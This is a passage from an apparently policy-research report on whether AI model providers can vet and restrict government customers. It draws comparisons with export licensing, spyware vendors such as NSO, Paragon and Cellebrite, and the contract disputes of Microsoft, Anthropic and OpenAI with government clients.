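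Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents out 900 H100s to a games company in Singapore. To comply, the operator has to trace the games company's ownership to its ultimate parent and find out where that parent has its headquarters. If the headquarters are in Shenzhen, the arrangement needs a licence. The operator also has to add up the computing power that all such customers use, and notice if one of them changes owners. US export law counts deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so not asking would be risky. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule calls for "robust due diligence" on customers, including indirect owners.

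The operator has to ask what the customer computes only to establish whether an exemption applies. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) mentions an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The rule would not stop the operator from serving the games company if it turned out to belong to a Singaporean family that sells crowd-monitoring software to police forces.

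The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that its chip controls have taken account of a buyer's ultimate parent since November 2023, wherever the buyer itself is located. Since January 2026, applicants for some chip licences have also had to show that the recipient will run rigorous know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. They must give the Bureau a list of remote users located in, or owned from, eight places including China, Russia and Venezuela, which is the closest thing in American law to an end-user certificate for the cloud.

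The November rule probably changes little for an ordinary API customer, who would rarely use hundreds of chips at once, but it matters for the legal position. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that BIS has narrowed its old view of cloud services without abandoning it. BIS still attaches the duty to the supply of a physical chip and then asks who will use the chip remotely. It could attach human rights conditions in the same way, though these would affect a provider that already has its chips only when it bought more.

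### Rifles and model access compared

| Step | Rifles | Model access |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The type of weapon is on a control list | A general-purpose model is on no list, and the same one serves clinics and secret police |
| Licence | The state decides before export | The provider decides; the US government briefly required a licence for two models |
| End-user certificate | The final user signs it, and forgers can copy it | A customer can state its purpose at sign-up, but its own users may be several companies away |
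| Risk assessment | Officials can draw on embassies and intelligence reports | The provider knows less about the country but may be able to read the requests |
| Refusal | Stops the delivery; another state may sell | Stops the account; another provider or an open-weight model may serve |
| Check after delivery | A visit, if the host country agrees | A search of stored requests, unless the contract rules out storage |
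| Withdrawal | The state can withhold ammunition and spare parts | The next request fails |
| What remains | The rifles | Finished software, dossiers and lists of targets |

A provider's greatest advantage is that it can withdraw access, but finished software such as Lakana 360 keeps running after the customer is banned. If a customer wants to build surveillance tools, it therefore makes sense to decide before granting access, as the arms trade does before delivery. The provider could ask for a signed statement of the end user and purpose, check it, and refuse if the risk is too high. Continuing checks work better for a customer that needs the model every day to analyse people.

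### What a human rights version would need

The American measures of 2026 served national security. BIS said the November rule would keep sensitive technology from being used to threaten the United States, and the June order concerned hacking and foreign military intelligence. Both sort people and companies by where they or their owners come from, not by what they do. A human rights test would have to start from the use and the user's record, as Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty does.

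Part of the legal basis for such checks already exists. In October 2019 BIS put 28 Chinese police bodies and companies on the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang, and in 2023 it confirmed that protecting human rights can justify a listing. But a listing restricts exports of goods, software and technology, and on BIS's traditional view, using a hosted model is none of these. A listing could therefore stop a surveillance company outside China from buying an American chip but not an API account. Congress could close this gap by extending the list to model access. It could also adopt a rule like the EU's Article 5, requiring a provider to notify the authorities when it learns that a foreign customer intends to use its model for repression.

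Any such system would need published criteria. On 18 June 2026 four members of the U.S. House of Representatives, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities and who could restore access. In August senators argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that evaluating frontier models requires a statutory framework. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework that month but kept it secret. If human rights licensing worked like this, a campaign group could not tell whether officials had ignored its evidence about an abusive agency, and an innocent customer could not find out how to get its access back.

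Export law also does not apply to domestic sales. An American police department's use of an American model would not trigger an export review, however harmful it was, so the provider's own due diligence would have to cover domestic customers.

Even for foreign customers, the licensing state may be a poor judge. Israel's defence ministry, for instance, licensed exports of spyware that government customers went on to use against journalists. Governments also sell weapons to allies with bad human rights records because they value the alliance, and the same officials would decide whether an ally's interior ministry could use a model. A licence might then make matters worse, because the provider could cite it as official approval.

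## Did human rights policies restrain the makers of spyware?

Human rights policies occasionally restrained spyware makers, mostly after outsiders had exposed an abuse. Commercial spyware is software for secretly breaking into phones and computers, and it is sold mostly to governments. Its makers are the closest precedent for customer due diligence at a model provider, because they also sell a digital product to state agencies, some of which use it against critics. NSO Group, the best known spyware maker, had a written procedure based on the UN Guiding Principles.

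### NSO Group's review procedure

NSO is an Israeli company whose spyware, Pegasus, can copy the contents of a phone without the owner noticing. The company adopted a human rights policy in September 2019. Amnesty International's *Israeli spyware firm NSO must match words with action* (2019) responded that the policy came too late for people such as Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati activist and Pegasus target who had received a ten-year prison sentence.

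A detailed review procedure followed in April 2020. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) describes its six steps. Suppose a country's interior ministry wants to buy Pegasus. NSO's compliance staff first score the country from 1 to 100, using published indices of factors such as press freedom, corruption and the rule of law. NSO does not sell to countries that score below 25, and it keeps a list of 58 countries with which it does no business. The staff also grade the sale itself, based on the type of agency and where it could use the product. The score and the grade together determine whether the sale is rated low, moderate or elevated risk, or refused.

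If the sale passes this step, NSO's staff investigate the ministry. For a riskier customer, they may interview officials, commission a report from outside investigators and get a legal opinion on the country's surveillance law. The general counsel sets the final risk rating, and managers decide whether to sell. They can attach conditions, such as a lower cap on the number of phones or regular on-site audits. NSO repeats the review at least once a year.

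The contract allows the ministry to use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime. It forbids targeting people for their political opinions, and requires the ministry to investigate alleged abuses and cooperate with NSO's inquiries. Where national law is weak, the ministry must also set up a complaints procedure for outsiders and get an independent authority's written approval for its surveillance.

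NSO probably published more detail about how it vetted government customers than any model provider has. But the management committee that decided on sales consisted of the chief executive, the head of the client business and the general counsel, who also had reasons to want those sales. A board committee could veto risky sales, but the chief executive and the general counsel sat on it too, and NSO described only one of its five members as independent.

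NSO also has limited means of checking what customers do. Pegasus keeps a log of each operator's activity, including the phones targeted, and customers cannot alter it. NSO opens the log only during an investigation and with the customer's permission, so it normally needs someone else to report abuse. It can suspend a customer that refuses to cooperate, and it has a "kill switch" that shuts the whole system down remotely.

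### What NSO says it refused

In its 2021 *NSO Transparency Report*, NSO Group said it had turned down sales worth more than $300 million. The Jerusalem Post published other figures from the report, including the number of customers cut off. Later reports also gave such figures, but *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) points out that NSO left them out of its January 2026 report. The company was trying to enter the American market at the time.

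| Period | Misuse investigations | Customers cut off | Sales refused over human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to mid-2021 | 12 in 2020, including preliminary reviews | 5 since 2016 | More than $300 million |
| 2021 to 2023 | 19 | 6 suspended or terminated | About 10% of new opportunities |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | $20 million |
| 2025 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Cutting off the six customers in the second period cost NSO $57 million in revenue, or nearly $10 million each. The company would hardly have given up that much for a policy that existed only for publicity.

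The figures are hard to check, however, because NSO names none of the customers. The Star's *NSO Group burned up most of its cash to shift away from Pegasus* (2021) cites a person with knowledge of the matter who counted at least seven customers cut off since 2019. Court documents that became public in 2024 gave a total of ten. These numbers may cover different periods or use different definitions, but outsiders cannot reconcile them. The refused sales are even harder to interpret, because NSO loses no revenue by turning away a buyer that Israel's defence ministry would have blocked anyway. The ministry must license each sale of Pegasus, and NSO acknowledges that the ministry has rejected several applications.

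NSO said that reports of misuse fell significantly in 2022 and 2023 and credited its compliance work. But reports would also fall if customers hid their abuse of Pegasus better and researchers found less of it. In 2020, outside whistleblowers, journalists or campaign groups prompted 11 of NSO's 12 inquiries.

### Abuses before and after the policy

In July 2021 a group of news organisations called the Pegasus Project reported on a leaked list of phone numbers. According to Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group*, the list held more than 50,000 numbers that NSO's clients in at least ten countries had selected for surveillance. NSO disputed this description, and a number's presence on the list does not prove that anyone hacked the phone. But when Amnesty's technicians examined 67 phones from the list, they found traces of NSO's Pegasus spyware on 37.

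Many of the list's entries date from before September 2019, so they are a poor test of the policy. El Salvador is a better test because the review procedure was already in force during the attacks there. Forensic researchers found that someone had used Pegasus against 35 journalists and activists in the country between July 2020 and November 2021.

The latest cases come from Serbia, where students have led protests against corruption since November 2024. In March 2025 researchers reported attempts to infect the phones of two Serbian investigative journalists with Pegasus. A year later the targets included politicians and academics. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, concludes with high confidence that Pegasus was used to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, who supports the students. Investigators counted at least 14 people in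 Serbia who were targeted with advanced spyware in 2026, several of them shortly before local elections. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, called this the country's biggest wave of spyware so far.

NSO sells only to governments, so a state agency was probably responsible. The 2025 report should have triggered at least a preliminary review under NSO's own procedure. NSO does not confirm who its customers are, so the people targeted in 2026 cannot find out whether it conducted that review.

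A country's score can also be falsely reassuring. Poland, Spain and Hungary are EU members, and at least the first two would presumably have scored well on most of NSO's indices. Yet Poland's anti-corruption bureau used Pegasus on Krzysztof Brejza while he was running the opposition's election campaign in 2019. Brejza told Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, that the attackers took 85,000 messages covering ten years, and that national television broadcast altered versions of some of them. To foresee the abuse, NSO would have had to ask whether anyone could stop the agency from serving the ruling party.

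### What WhatsApp's lawsuit revealed

In October 2019 WhatsApp and its parent company, now called Meta, sued NSO in California. According to the digital rights group Access Now, they accused NSO of using WhatsApp's servers to send Pegasus to more than 1,400 people in 20 countries. NSO argued that it had acted for foreign governments and shared their immunity from lawsuits, but the American courts rejected this argument. In December 2024 the trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, found NSO liable for breaking computer crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service.

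The case produced the best evidence so far of how a spyware vendor works. Kirchgaessner (2024), in *NSO*, reported on sworn testimony that NSO itself installed Pegasus on phones and extracted the data, and that a customer only had to enter the target's number. NSO replied, as it always had, that only its customers operate the system, and said that its employees cannot see what customers collect. Both accounts could be accurate, because an automated system can hack a phone for a customer without any employee knowing whose phone it is.

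Nobody showed that NSO's staff chose the 1,400 targets. But the company had designed the attack, kept it working when WhatsApp changed its software, and continued to use WhatsApp for a time after WhatsApp sued. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports, citing court papers, that customers paid up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence to use these methods. Under the Guiding Principles, NSO looks like a contributor to the harm rather than a company merely linked to it, because its own system carried out the hack.

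In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $444,000 to cover its costs and $167 million in punitive damages. In October the judge cut the punitive damages to $4 million, about nine times the compensation, according to PureSource News. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) gives the final total as $4,447,190. NSO could have earned more than that by selling one of its most expensive licences for a year. None of the money was for the people whose phones NSO's customers had targeted.

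The injunction was a bigger threat. On 17 October 2025 Hamilton ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). In December the judge refused to suspend the order during NSO's appeal, because the company had not made a strong case that it would win (MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025)). Eleven organisations supported WhatsApp in the appeal (Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026)). In June 2026 WhatsApp alleged that NSO was still targeting its users and said it was asking the court to hold NSO in contempt (WhatsApp's *Fighting Spyware* (2026)).

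### What happens when a vendor cuts a customer off

Paragon, which was founded in Israel in 2019 and competes with NSO, promoted its Graphite spyware as a more responsible product. In January 2025 WhatsApp notified about 90 people that they had been targeted with it, including Francesco Cancellato, an Italian journalist, and activists who help migrants at sea. Within about a week, Paragon had ended its contract with Italy, according to *Owner of spyware used in alleged WhatsApp breach ends contract with Italy* (Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida, 2025). Deibert (2025) argues in *Paragon's Spyware* that Citizen Lab's findings cast doubt on the safeguards the company claimed to have.

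Paragon acted much faster than NSO usually had, possibly because it had an American owner and wanted American government customers. But it never established what had happened. An Italian parliamentary committee concluded that the intelligence services had not used Graphite on Cancellato. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Paragon replied that it had offered Italy a way to check and had ended its contracts after the authorities declined. The committee found the surveillance of three of the activists lawful, which the three dispute. In June 2026, Violante reported in *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* that Italian prosecutors had been investigating for over a year and that Paragon had not answered requests sent through Israel.

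Paragon could not have investigated alone, because it has no technical way of knowing whether customers misuse Graphite. It also cannot disable a customer directly, but it says Graphite stops working within about 12 hours if it gets no updates. Sandvik (2026) relays all this from the magazine WIRED in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London*. If this is right, withholding updates works almost as well as an off switch. Paragon's business does not seem to have suffered. Smalley (2026), in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*, reports that Paragon and the American company it merged with earned $267 million in the year to June, 29% more than the year before.

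Cellebrite, another Israeli company, has had more trouble making a cut-off effective. It sells tools that copy data from phones the police already hold. TechNadu's *Serbian Police Unlock and Plant ‘NoviSpy’ Spyware on Journalist’s Phone via Cellebrite* (2024) summarises Amnesty's findings that police extracted 1.6 GB of data from the phone of Slaviša Milanov, a Serbian journalist, and installed their own spyware, NoviSpy. In February 2025, about two months after Amnesty published its evidence, Cellebrite announced that it had stopped the customers concerned from using its products. But the Serbian state still had other tools, and in 2026 researchers found a variant of NoviSpy on activists' devices.

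The Russian authorities kept using Cellebrite's tools after the company cancelled its contracts there in March 2021. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* shows that they used them that June on the iPhone of Andrey Pivovarov, an opposition activist whom a court later sentenced to four years in prison. The older tools could work offline, and most of their functions kept working after the updates stopped. Cellebrite replied that the authorities' use of the tools was unauthorised and that its old hardware no longer works on modern phones. The company says it is moving all customers to licences that stop working when they expire.

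Citizen Lab also found no sign that Cellebrite had cancelled its contracts in Kenya and Jordan, although there is forensic evidence of abuse in both countries too. Hong Kong authorities reportedly kept buying its tools and updates from resellers after Cellebrite stopped selling there.

### Leaks, prosecutions and sanctions

The case of the Italian vendor Hacking Team shows that a public commitment may do little to restrain a company. Hacking Team promised not to sell to governments on international blacklists and to stop supporting customers that abused its software. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including an invoice for €480,000 to Sudan's intelligence service. The company had told UN sanctions investigators only that it had no current business in Sudan. After researchers reported that Ethiopia had used the software against exiled journalists, Hacking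 Team suspended the account, but its emails show that managers soon discussed a new contract. In 2016 Italy withdrew the company's general export licence. Without the leak, outsiders would have had little evidence to challenge what the company said about its conduct.

French prosecutors and judges have tried using criminal law against surveillance companies. The French company Amesys sold an internet monitoring system to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya in 2007, and a related company, Nexa, later sold one to Egypt. Human rights groups filed a complaint about Amesys in 2011. Ten years later, investigating judges charged both companies and several executives with complicity in torture. The charges in the Nexa case also included complicity in enforced disappearances. An appeal court later annulled the charges against Nexa. These cases show that a supplier can face prosecution in France over a customer's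 crimes, but charges that take ten years to arrive do little to discourage sales in the short term.

The United States has used sanctions, which are faster. Intellexa, a network of companies that sells the Predator spyware, has supplied Egypt's intelligence services and a paramilitary group in Sudan, according to ICIJ, an organisation of investigative journalists. In two rounds of sanctions in 2024, the US Treasury barred Americans from doing business with certain people and companies in the network. But according to a December 2025 Google analysis cited in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter, Intellexa has "adapted, evaded restrictions, and continues selling digital weapons".

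On 30 December 2025, less than four weeks after that analysis, the Treasury took three people off the sanctions list. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* names them as Merom Harpaz, Andrea Gambazzi and Sara Hamou, a specialist in setting up offshore companies. The senators complained that the Treasury had not given their committee a reason. A US official told reporters that the three had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. That could be true, but when the Treasury lifts sanctions without a public explanation, other vendors can infer that they may only need to wait.

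In Greece, a court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa on 26 February 2026, including its founder, Tal Dilian. Rijtano reports that this was the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The journalist Thanasis Koukakis, whose phone had been infected with Predator spyware, waited almost five years for the ruling. The executives face up to eight years in prison, but their sentences are suspended pending appeal, and nobody has identified the officials who ordered the surveillance.

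### The Pall Mall Process

France and the United Kingdom started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on rules for the trade in commercial hacking tools. It brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. The participating governments accept that police and intelligence agencies may have legitimate uses for such tools, so they aim to limit misuse rather than ban the tools.

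In April 2025 the process produced a voluntary code of practice for states, which more than twenty governments soon endorsed. Its four principles are accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. A government that follows the code should, for example, set legal limits on its own agencies' use of spyware, have someone independent supervise that use, control exports, consider a vendor's conduct before buying from it, and support victims.

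The purchasing rule is promising because nearly all spyware customers are governments. If the richest governments bought only from vendors that had passed an independent audit, a vendor would have a commercial reason to refuse to sell to an abusive agency. But no one can enforce the code, and Israel, where several leading vendors are based, was not among the first governments to endorse it.

The process can also help a vendor's reputation without changing its behaviour. In January 2026 NSO used its transparency report to advertise its participation in the process. Civil society groups responded by accusing spyware makers of using diplomacy to whitewash their records, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. A model provider could use a voluntary code on AI in the same way, unless membership depended on independently checked evidence.

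### Why the policies achieved so little

Money is part of the explanation. NSO had only 56 customers in 31 countries at the end of 2023, so each one mattered. According to the Star's source, the seven contracts that NSO had ended since 2019 were worth $80 million to $100 million a year, equal to a third or more of its 2020 revenue of roughly $240 million. Few executives would accept such a loss because of a rumour, and NSO's own procedure let them decide how much evidence was enough.

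Secrecy made that evidence scarce. Intelligence agencies do not want a foreign company to know whom they are watching, and NSO says it should not know. Its contracts also prevent it from telling a victim whether a particular agency is a customer. A complaints procedure is of limited use to people who don't know they have been hacked, or who would have to complain to the agency that hacked them.

An independent auditor with access to the logs could have solved part of this problem without revealing targets to NSO's staff. Amnesty International (2021) wrote that it was unclear whether NSO's promised audits had begun, or whether an independent third party would carry them out. By 2023 NSO had developed rules for some riskier customers that allowed an independent third party to review records after an allegation. The review again required the customer's consent, so an agency that had misused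 the spyware could refuse and risk suspension.

Outsiders therefore did most of the detecting. They had an unusual advantage because spyware leaves traces on the victim's phone. WhatsApp and Apple warn users they believe have been targeted, and laboratories such as Citizen Lab can then examine the phones. This work is slow and specialised. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* (October 2026), for instance, reported the first confirmed case of targeted advertisements delivering spyware without a click. The spyware came from Candiru, another Israeli vendor, and was delivered to devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera.

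Vendors changed their behaviour most clearly when exposure threatened their business. The United States put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021, which restricted the company's access to American technology. NSO was already spending heavily that year on drone monitoring and data analysis products to move away from Pegasus. Cellebrite left Russia after a lawyer filed a court petition in Israel, and left Bangladesh after a campaign against its stock market listing. The policies were still useful in these cases because critics could cite them as a standard and staff could follow their procedure for ending a contract, but the pressure to do so came from elsewhere.

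Victims gained the least. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a fund for their legal costs and an independent laboratory to examine their phones. Saskia Bricmont, who served on the Parliament's spyware inquiry, told Rijtano that "nothing has been done" since. In Spain and Hungary, victims cannot get basic information about the surveillance because the authorities cite national security.

### How far the comparison with model providers holds

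| | Spyware vendors | Model providers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the product | Secret access to phones and computers | Almost any task that involves text or code |
| Number of customers | Usually dozens; NSO had 56 | Up to millions |
| Cost of losing an abusive customer | Often millions of dollars a year | Usually trivial, but large for a major government or company |
| View of the customer's conduct | NSO needs permission to open the log; Paragon has no technical means | Often good, but poor with zero data retention, private deployment or resale |
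| Ability to stop the service | Varies from NSO's kill switch to Cellebrite's old offline tools | Immediate on the provider's own servers |
| Evidence available to victims | Traces on a phone | Usually none |

A spyware company that refused every agency likely to abuse its product might have few customers left, but a model provider could refuse the same agencies and still sell to banks, hospitals and software firms. The failure of due diligence at spyware companies therefore does not prove that it must fail at companies with millions of ordinary buyers.

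But those millions of buyers also make careful vetting harder. NSO's compliance team consisted of four lawyers, or one for every 14 customers. At that ratio, a provider with 5,000 high-risk accounts would need about 360. NSO also knew that every customer was a government agency planning to spy on people, while a provider first has to work out which customers are doing anything of the kind. (Some may be surveillance vendors themselves, as S2T appears to be.)

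The most worrying difference for the public is that outsiders are less able to detect the misuse of a model than the use of spyware. A laboratory may find spyware on a journalist's phone years after police hacked it, but if police paste the journalist's articles into a model and ask for a profile, they leave no trace on the phone. WhatsApp has no reason to send a warning, since nobody has attacked its service. Only the customer, the provider and perhaps a reseller have useful records, so outsiders could prompt very few investigations at a model provider unless the customer's documents leaked or the provider published what it found. A provider therefore has to do for itself much of what Citizen Lab, Amnesty and WhatsApp did for the spyware industry, or let independent auditors do it.

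So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have done better on this than NSO did, because they could examine requests and found abusive customers that way. With a private deployment or zero data retention, a provider would be much closer to NSO's position. It would know which agency its customer was and have a strict contract, but it would have to rely on that agency to report its own abuses.

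## Can a provider hold its own rules against a powerful government customer?

A provider can refuse to sell to a government, but the government may punish it for refusing. If the provider sells, it may not be able to check how the customer uses the model. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have all faced this problem. Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli intelligence unit after journalists exposed the unit's mass surveillance. Anthropic kept two restrictions and lost the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) as a customer. OpenAI accepted the department's demand to allow "all lawful purposes" and negotiated some limits of its own.

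### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In May 2025 Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It had interviewed dozens of employees, read internal documents and hired an outside firm. Microsoft sold software, cloud services and AI services such as translation to Israel's defence ministry, and its standard terms forbade using them to harm people. But it admitted it could not see what customers did with Microsoft software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

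The Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the reports about Unit 8200 on 6 August. According to Amnesty International, the unit's system on Microsoft's Azure cloud collected, stored, replayed and analysed millions of civilian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees about the first results on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages. Smith wrote that the company had not opened any of the ministry's content, because it had promised its customers privacy. The reviewers found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft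 then disabled specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services.

Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. This only partly excuses the failure of the first review. The storage figures were in Microsoft's own records, so the company could have asked, without listening to any calls, why a foreign military needed so much space in the Netherlands.

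Microsoft's withdrawal probably did little for the people whose calls the unit had stored. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces the Guardian's finding that the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, whereas Microsoft disabled the services seven weeks after it. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's request for comment.

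Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with other products. Microsoft's workers had also pressured the company, and The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance* reports that a dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example. But they always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California,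 2026) sets out this history, most of which neither side disputed.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. After delivering the model to the department or a contractor, it could not read requests, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. It had far less control than it has over an ordinary API customer.

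In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

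The argument about weapons is easier for a supplier to make, since any manufacturer can warn that its product is unsafe for a particular job. The argument about surveillance requires a company to judge that the law is inadequate, which many people would rather leave to Congress.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

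Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies began cutting off access within days.

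Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. Anthropic told a court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

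### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, both filed on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures that month. Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported that the government appealed the order on 2 April.

In a final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also found that Hegseth had misused the first law, which Congress passed in 2010 to stop an "adversary" from sabotaging military systems. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, and its lawyers had backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic might have secret access to deployed models.

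Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. The ruling also protects human rights policies less than it may seem to, because much of it concerns free speech. A company that quietly refused the same contract terms would have a weaker retaliation claim, though it could still argue that it was not an adversary.

The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) reached the opposite result on 25 September under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It voted two to one to allow the department to exclude Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a security risk.

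The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it in order to "deny" or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that these words require bad intent. The majority decided that "manipulate" can simply mean control, and "deny" can mean decline to allow something. It judged Anthropic by its conduct, regardless of its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deceptive sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department considers unreasonable.

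In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly fears that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. The association has an obvious interest, but its reading fits the majority's reasoning, which would apply equally to a small software firm with an openly stated ban on surveillance.

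On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November. For now the department may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, although Lin has ruled the wider campaign against Anthropic illegal.

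### OpenAI's contract with the department

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" and publishes some of the contract's wording. On 2 March, after criticism, the two sides added stronger language on surveillance.

| OpenAI's stated limit | What the published wording forbids | What it may leave open |
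|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | Intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including with data bought from companies | Surveillance of other people abroad; collection that the department calls unintentional |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Uses for which no such rule requires human control |
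| No high-stakes automated decisions | Making decisions that the same rules reserve for a human | Decisions for which no rule requires a human |

The contract otherwise allows "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says its limits refer to the law and policies as they exist today, so the department could not weaken them by changing its own rules. This would matter most for weapons, but among the published provisions, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a version date. The clause on human control refers only to "Department policy". Unless unpublished parts of the contract are clearer, the two sides could disagree about which version of the policy applies.

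OpenAI relies on keeping the model in the cloud, where it runs and updates its own classifiers, to enforce the limits on the department's use. It does not install the model on "edge" devices, such as a drone's onboard computer. This makes some autonomous weapons impractical, because a drone that has to attack without a reliable connection could not depend on a distant server. It does not prevent the model from helping staff choose targets before a drone takes off.

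OpenAI also has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers on the project, and it can end the contract if the department breaches it. OpenAI says its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. That claim is plausible for enforcement, since Anthropic could not see or stop anything the department did with Claude.

Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees. He was attacking a rival that had just won the business Anthropic lost, but the criticism has some merit. A classifier may detect a request to combine someone's travel records, purchases and messages, but it can't easily determine whether that person is a foreign spy or an American journalist, or whether the agency obtained the records lawfully. Cleared staff might be able to find out, if the department answers their questions.

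The blogger drew337494 objects in *Perfectly Transparent* that enforcement is meaningless if the contract forbids nothing, and points out that the weapons directive requires testing but does not ban autonomous weapons. This criticism is fair for the weapons clause but too harsh on surveillance since the March amendment, which prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, even with data an agency could legally buy. The amendment also excludes the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), unless they sign a new agreement.

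### Who should decide what a government may do with a model?

Both sides of the dispute accept that a company can refuse to sell to the military. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government can decline to buy a model it dislikes (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). The two sides disagree about whether a company may sell a model for some lawful uses but not others, and about what the government may do to a company that insists on such limits.

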